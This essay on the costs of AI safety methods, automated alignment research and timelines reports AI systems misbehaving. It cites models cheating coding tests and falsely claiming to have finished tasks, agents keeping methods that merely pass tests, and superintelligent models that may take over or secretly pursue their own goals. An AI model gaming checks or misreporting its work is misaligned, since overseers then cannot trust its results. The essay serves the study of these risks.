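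Spending more money does not always make up for a slower AI. Research can still finish on schedule if the safe AI needs 11 times as many computers running in parallel, but a year's work takes 11 years if each step of its reasoning takes 11 times as long. Leike therefore wanted to keep delays short even where high running costs were acceptable. If alignment research fell behind, developers would have to slow down or pause, which he expected to be very hard to coordinate.

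### Racing an AI that pays no tax

Critics of this idea point out that another AI may be working on making AI more capable, without the added burden of safe methods. Its job may also be easier, because researchers can measure capability with tests.

Suppose a company gives 10% of its research computing to alignment and 90% to capabilities. With a tax of 1,000%, the alignment researchers get an eleventh as much work from the same amount of computing, so the capabilities researchers get 99 times as much work done overall. Alignment research could still keep up if it needed far less work, or if the safe AI had a long enough head start.

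Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of AI debate, described another disadvantage in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He imagined that capabilities research and alignment research each failed on 20% of new models. When capabilities research fails, the company gets a weak model, notices and tries again. When alignment research fails on a superintelligent model, the model may take over before anyone can correct the mistake. Over five generations, capabilities researchers would expect to lose one, while alignment researchers would have only about a 33% chance of avoiding any failure.

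### How far behind a costly method falls

The price of AI is falling so quickly that even a very expensive method may soon cost what an ordinary model costs today. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the decline for the research group Epoch AI, using five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost of reaching a given score fell about 13-fold a year. In one case, it fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

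This rate can be used to convert extra cost into a delay. If a safety method multiplies the cost of an answer by *k*, the price returns to its starting level after

12 × log(*k*) ÷ log(13) months.

Doubling the cost therefore means a lag of about 3 months, and multiplying it by 100 means a lag of about 22 months. But the rate is an average. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell 75-fold a year when a level of performance was new and 4.7-fold a year two years later. The table gives the lag in months at all three rates.

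| Cost compared with the same AI without the method | Prices fall 75-fold a year | 13-fold a year | 4.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24 times (Anthropic's classifiers in early 2025) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 2 times | 1.9 | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| 10 times | 6 | 11 | 18 |
| 100 times | 13 | 22 | 36 |
| 1,000 times (the upper figure for OpenAI's sparse models) | 19 | 32 | 54 |

Other estimates of the rate vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites figures from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. A hundredfold cost would mean a lag of about four years at the slowest rate and eight months at the fastest.

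None of these lags reduces the tax, because a rival's unchecked answers become cheaper at the same rate. The lag matters most to a buyer with a fixed budget and no rival, roughly the position Leike had in mind. With a hundredfold overhead, that buyer can afford an AI about as capable as the same money would have bought 22 months earlier without the overhead.

The conversion also assumes that the method multiplies costs by the same factor for every model and task, which a method with exponential cost would not do. Much of the fall in price comes from replacing old models with new ones, so the safety method has to work on each new model too. Christiano's requirement that a method be scalable therefore still applies, even if its users can wait for lower prices.

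Human labour does not become 13 times cheaper each year. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article argued that the cost of finished work also includes retries, checking and the person who approves the result, and expected that total to fall much more slowly. A debate that needs hundreds of human judgements would have the same problem. Another reader noted that investors' money lets AI companies sell at a loss, so part of the fall in price may not reflect better technology.

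### Resolution's bet on theory

In 2026, Irving founded a nonprofit called Resolution with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to raise $100–150 million at first. If its early work succeeds, it hopes to raise at least ten times as much, largely to pay for AI that does research.

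Resolution's founders think theory will make this research easier to automate. An AI can produce more experiments than people can interpret, but a program can check a proof. Irving adds that proofs provide a clear training signal, so models are already better at proving theorems than at tasks that need human judgement. He imagines people choosing the definitions while AI suggests conjectures, proves them or finds counterexamples, and runs numerical experiments. Researchers would then test the theory's predictions on real models, which would give them a second way to reject false results.

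Resolution gives two reasons why AI systems may now be able to do this work. Coding agents have been good enough to run experiments since late 2025, and frontier models have begun to settle open problems in mathematics, for example by disproving the Erdős unit distance conjecture. OpenAI's machine-checked result on matrix multiplication is a later example.

The first of these dates is a problem for Leike's higher figure. In December 2026, a researcher who accepted a hundredfold overhead without a larger budget would be using AI systems about as capable as those of February 2025, when agents could not yet run experiments reliably. With a tenfold overhead, the systems would be comparable to those of January 2026, which were just good enough. A budget 100 times as large would remove the problem, which is one reason Resolution wants so much money for computing.

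The history of research on debate suggests that proof checking can catch faulty theorems but not unrealistic assumptions. A proof checker would have rejected the faulty theorem about prover-estimator debate that appeared in 2025. It would have accepted the 2018 theorem, which was correct but assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. People found that weakness by running debates. Resolution's founders acknowledge that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that the best human researchers are still better than AI at deciding what to prove. They also expect their proofs to cover only simplified models of training, so even a correct proof will need support from experiments.

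Whether this can succeed in a few years depends partly on how difficult the mathematics is. Irving thinks a plan that needed decades of difficult theory would probably fail, but that the right definitions may be fairly simple and that some could take only six months or a year to find. He noted in an October 2025 talk, which Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, that people had spent only a few thousand person-years on alignment, mostly on a handful of approaches. He compared the field to cryptography, where a few ideas made it possible to communicate securely with strangers. The comparison is a reason to look for similar ideas in alignment, but not to expect them, since most fields probably have none.

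Irving thinks the algorithms that work for alignment may be slower and more expensive than those that don't. He says developers might be able to use methods 2 to 10 times slower during a temporary pause. If "slower" means needing 2 to 10 times as much computing, these methods would lag by about 3 to 11 months at the average rate in the table.

### Research that looks right and isn't

Some of the same people have made the fullest case against relying on automated research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the plan could fail even if no AI deliberately sabotages it. Irving and Jacob Pfau, another of Resolution's founders, are co-authors.

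One scenario is a chain of AI agents in which each one helps show that the next is safe. At each step, people and agents combine their evidence to estimate the probability that the next agent is secretly pursuing its own goals. If the estimate is low enough, they release that agent and use it to study its successor.

Some of the work has clear criteria for success, such as writing the code for an experiment. Other parts are what Bowkis and colleagues call fuzzy tasks, on which experts can reasonably disagree. One example is deciding what a test on a weak model implies about a much stronger one. Capabilities researchers do less of this fuzzy work because they can usually measure what they are trying to improve, whereas nobody can safely release a superintelligent AI to find out whether it behaves well.

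When people reward an AI for research that convinces them, the errors that survive tend to be the ones they don't notice. The AI may also make mistakes no human would think to look for. For example, it might save a test for deceptive behaviour in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

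Combining the results is also difficult because their errors may have a common cause. Suppose ten papers all conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about six in a million. But if all ten depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false in a way that undermines them all, the chance is at least 10%. Papers by copies of the same model are especially likely to share assumptions because the copies had the same training.

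Debate does not yet solve this because its protocols split an argument into parts and combine the answers by a simple rule, whereas a safety assessment has to account for complicated connections between uncertain pieces of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing new protocols on questions that only experts can answer. They also propose asking an agent to replace a large body of research with a few new experiments that capture the research's findings, so that people have less to check.

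Some of these errors are already common. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished the task in 29% of samples. Companies have since released newer models. People can still catch many of these errors easily, but Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about future errors on questions where nobody knows the right answer.

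Their argument also applies to human alignment researchers, who make mistakes and share assumptions. It is therefore a reason to improve how everyone checks research, as well as to distrust automation. Resolution cites the paper and says it is not confident that automated research will work in time.

How much these errors matter depends on how forgiving the problem is. In his 2025 talk, Irving described two possible worlds, Adversaria and Basinland. In Adversaria, a capable AI exploits any gap between what its developers specified and what they wanted, so one undetected error could be fatal. In Basinland, training tends to make a nearly aligned model fully aligned, and several imperfect methods can work together. A chain of automated researchers is much more promising in Basinland, but Irving says nobody knows which world is closer to reality.

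### What AI has automated so far

The results so far mostly involve tasks with clear measures of success. Bowkis and colleagues report that agents already create test environments, monitor other models for misbehaviour and try to improve alignment metrics that people have chosen. One such metric measures how much a strong model can learn from a weaker model's supervision. Suppose the weak model scores 60% on a test, and the strong model would score 90% if it were trained on correct answers. If the strong model scores 75% after training on the weak model's answers, it has recovered half of the 30-point gap. An agent can try many training methods and keep whichever recovers the most, but a person still has to decide whether the score is evidence of how well the method would work for supervising a superintelligence.

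Reducing the cost of a known method is often the same kind of task. When Anthropic replaced a classifier with a probe that was much cheaper to run, its researchers could compare the two on the same jailbreak attempts and harmless requests. An agent could propose and test thousands of such replacements. AI has also saved labour in interpretability and formal verification. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim had a language model propose rules for when individual weights in a sparse model mattered, and Claude Code helped two researchers write one of the best formal verification tools.

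But an agent rewarded for making a method faster will keep any faster version that passes the tests, including one that fails where nobody tested it. This is Dewey's worry about approximations, except that agents would search for them much faster. A proof can help, as with alpha-beta pruning, which programmers can trust without testing every chess position. If researchers had a slow method they knew was safe, they could ask agents for a faster one and a proof that the two always agreed. Without a safe method to compare against, agents could only find faster ways to pass the tests.

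### How much time is left?

Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two to three years. He thinks the main uncertainty is whether AI will become good at planning and judgement, and not only at tasks with checkable answers. He expects these less measurable skills to lag, but not by years, because companies are collecting more and more data on them and AI is getting better at producing training data. When the interviewer suggested that superintelligence might take ten years, Irving agreed that this was possible and said he hoped so.

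*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week study reported in November 2026 by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

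The doubling is uncertain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast, depending on how it analysed the tests, and the figure was 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

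Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the overall rate of progress takes roughly ten times as much labour from Anthropic's researchers. Suppose better algorithms and more computing each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If computing still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three to bring the total from two to four. Under other plausible assumptions, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments, and in Cotra's simple model, tripling the rate of discovery without more computing for experiments takes nine times as much labour. Her tenfold estimate also allows for the easiest ideas being found first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate a 12-fold increase. If the acceleration kept compounding, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation would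 lead to superintelligence within a year.

The same model gives a rough estimate of how much AI could have shortened the slow histories in other fields. If labour becomes ten times as productive and experiments do not speed up, research goes about 3.2 times as fast. Viterbi's decoder, which took eight years to go from a proof to a cheap chip, would take two and a half. The 45 years from Shannon's theorem to turbo codes would shrink to 14. Pure theory needs few experiments, so it might get closer to the full tenfold speedup, which would reduce the 45 years to four and a half. Only the figure for Viterbi's decoder fits within Irving's two to three years, and all of these figures assume that AI helps alignment researchers as much as it helps Anthropic improve its models. METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, so it is of little use for judging the fuzzy parts of alignment.

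Others expect more time. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in November 2026 that changes in people and organisations, more than AI's capabilities, will determine how quickly AI affects the world. They take automated AI research seriously but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence, and they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. A test by Epoch AI that month gives them some support. *Our latest work* reports that none of the six models Epoch tried on its own staff's tasks, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard it sets for employees.

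The disagreement over timing also affects how much help alignment researchers can expect from AI. If AI remains much weaker at open-ended judgement, people will have to decide which methods are safe, but they may have years to do it and can leave much of the cost-cutting to AI. If AI soon acquires that judgement, it could help with the hardest parts of alignment research, but on Irving's account superintelligence would then be close, leaving little time to check the AI's work.
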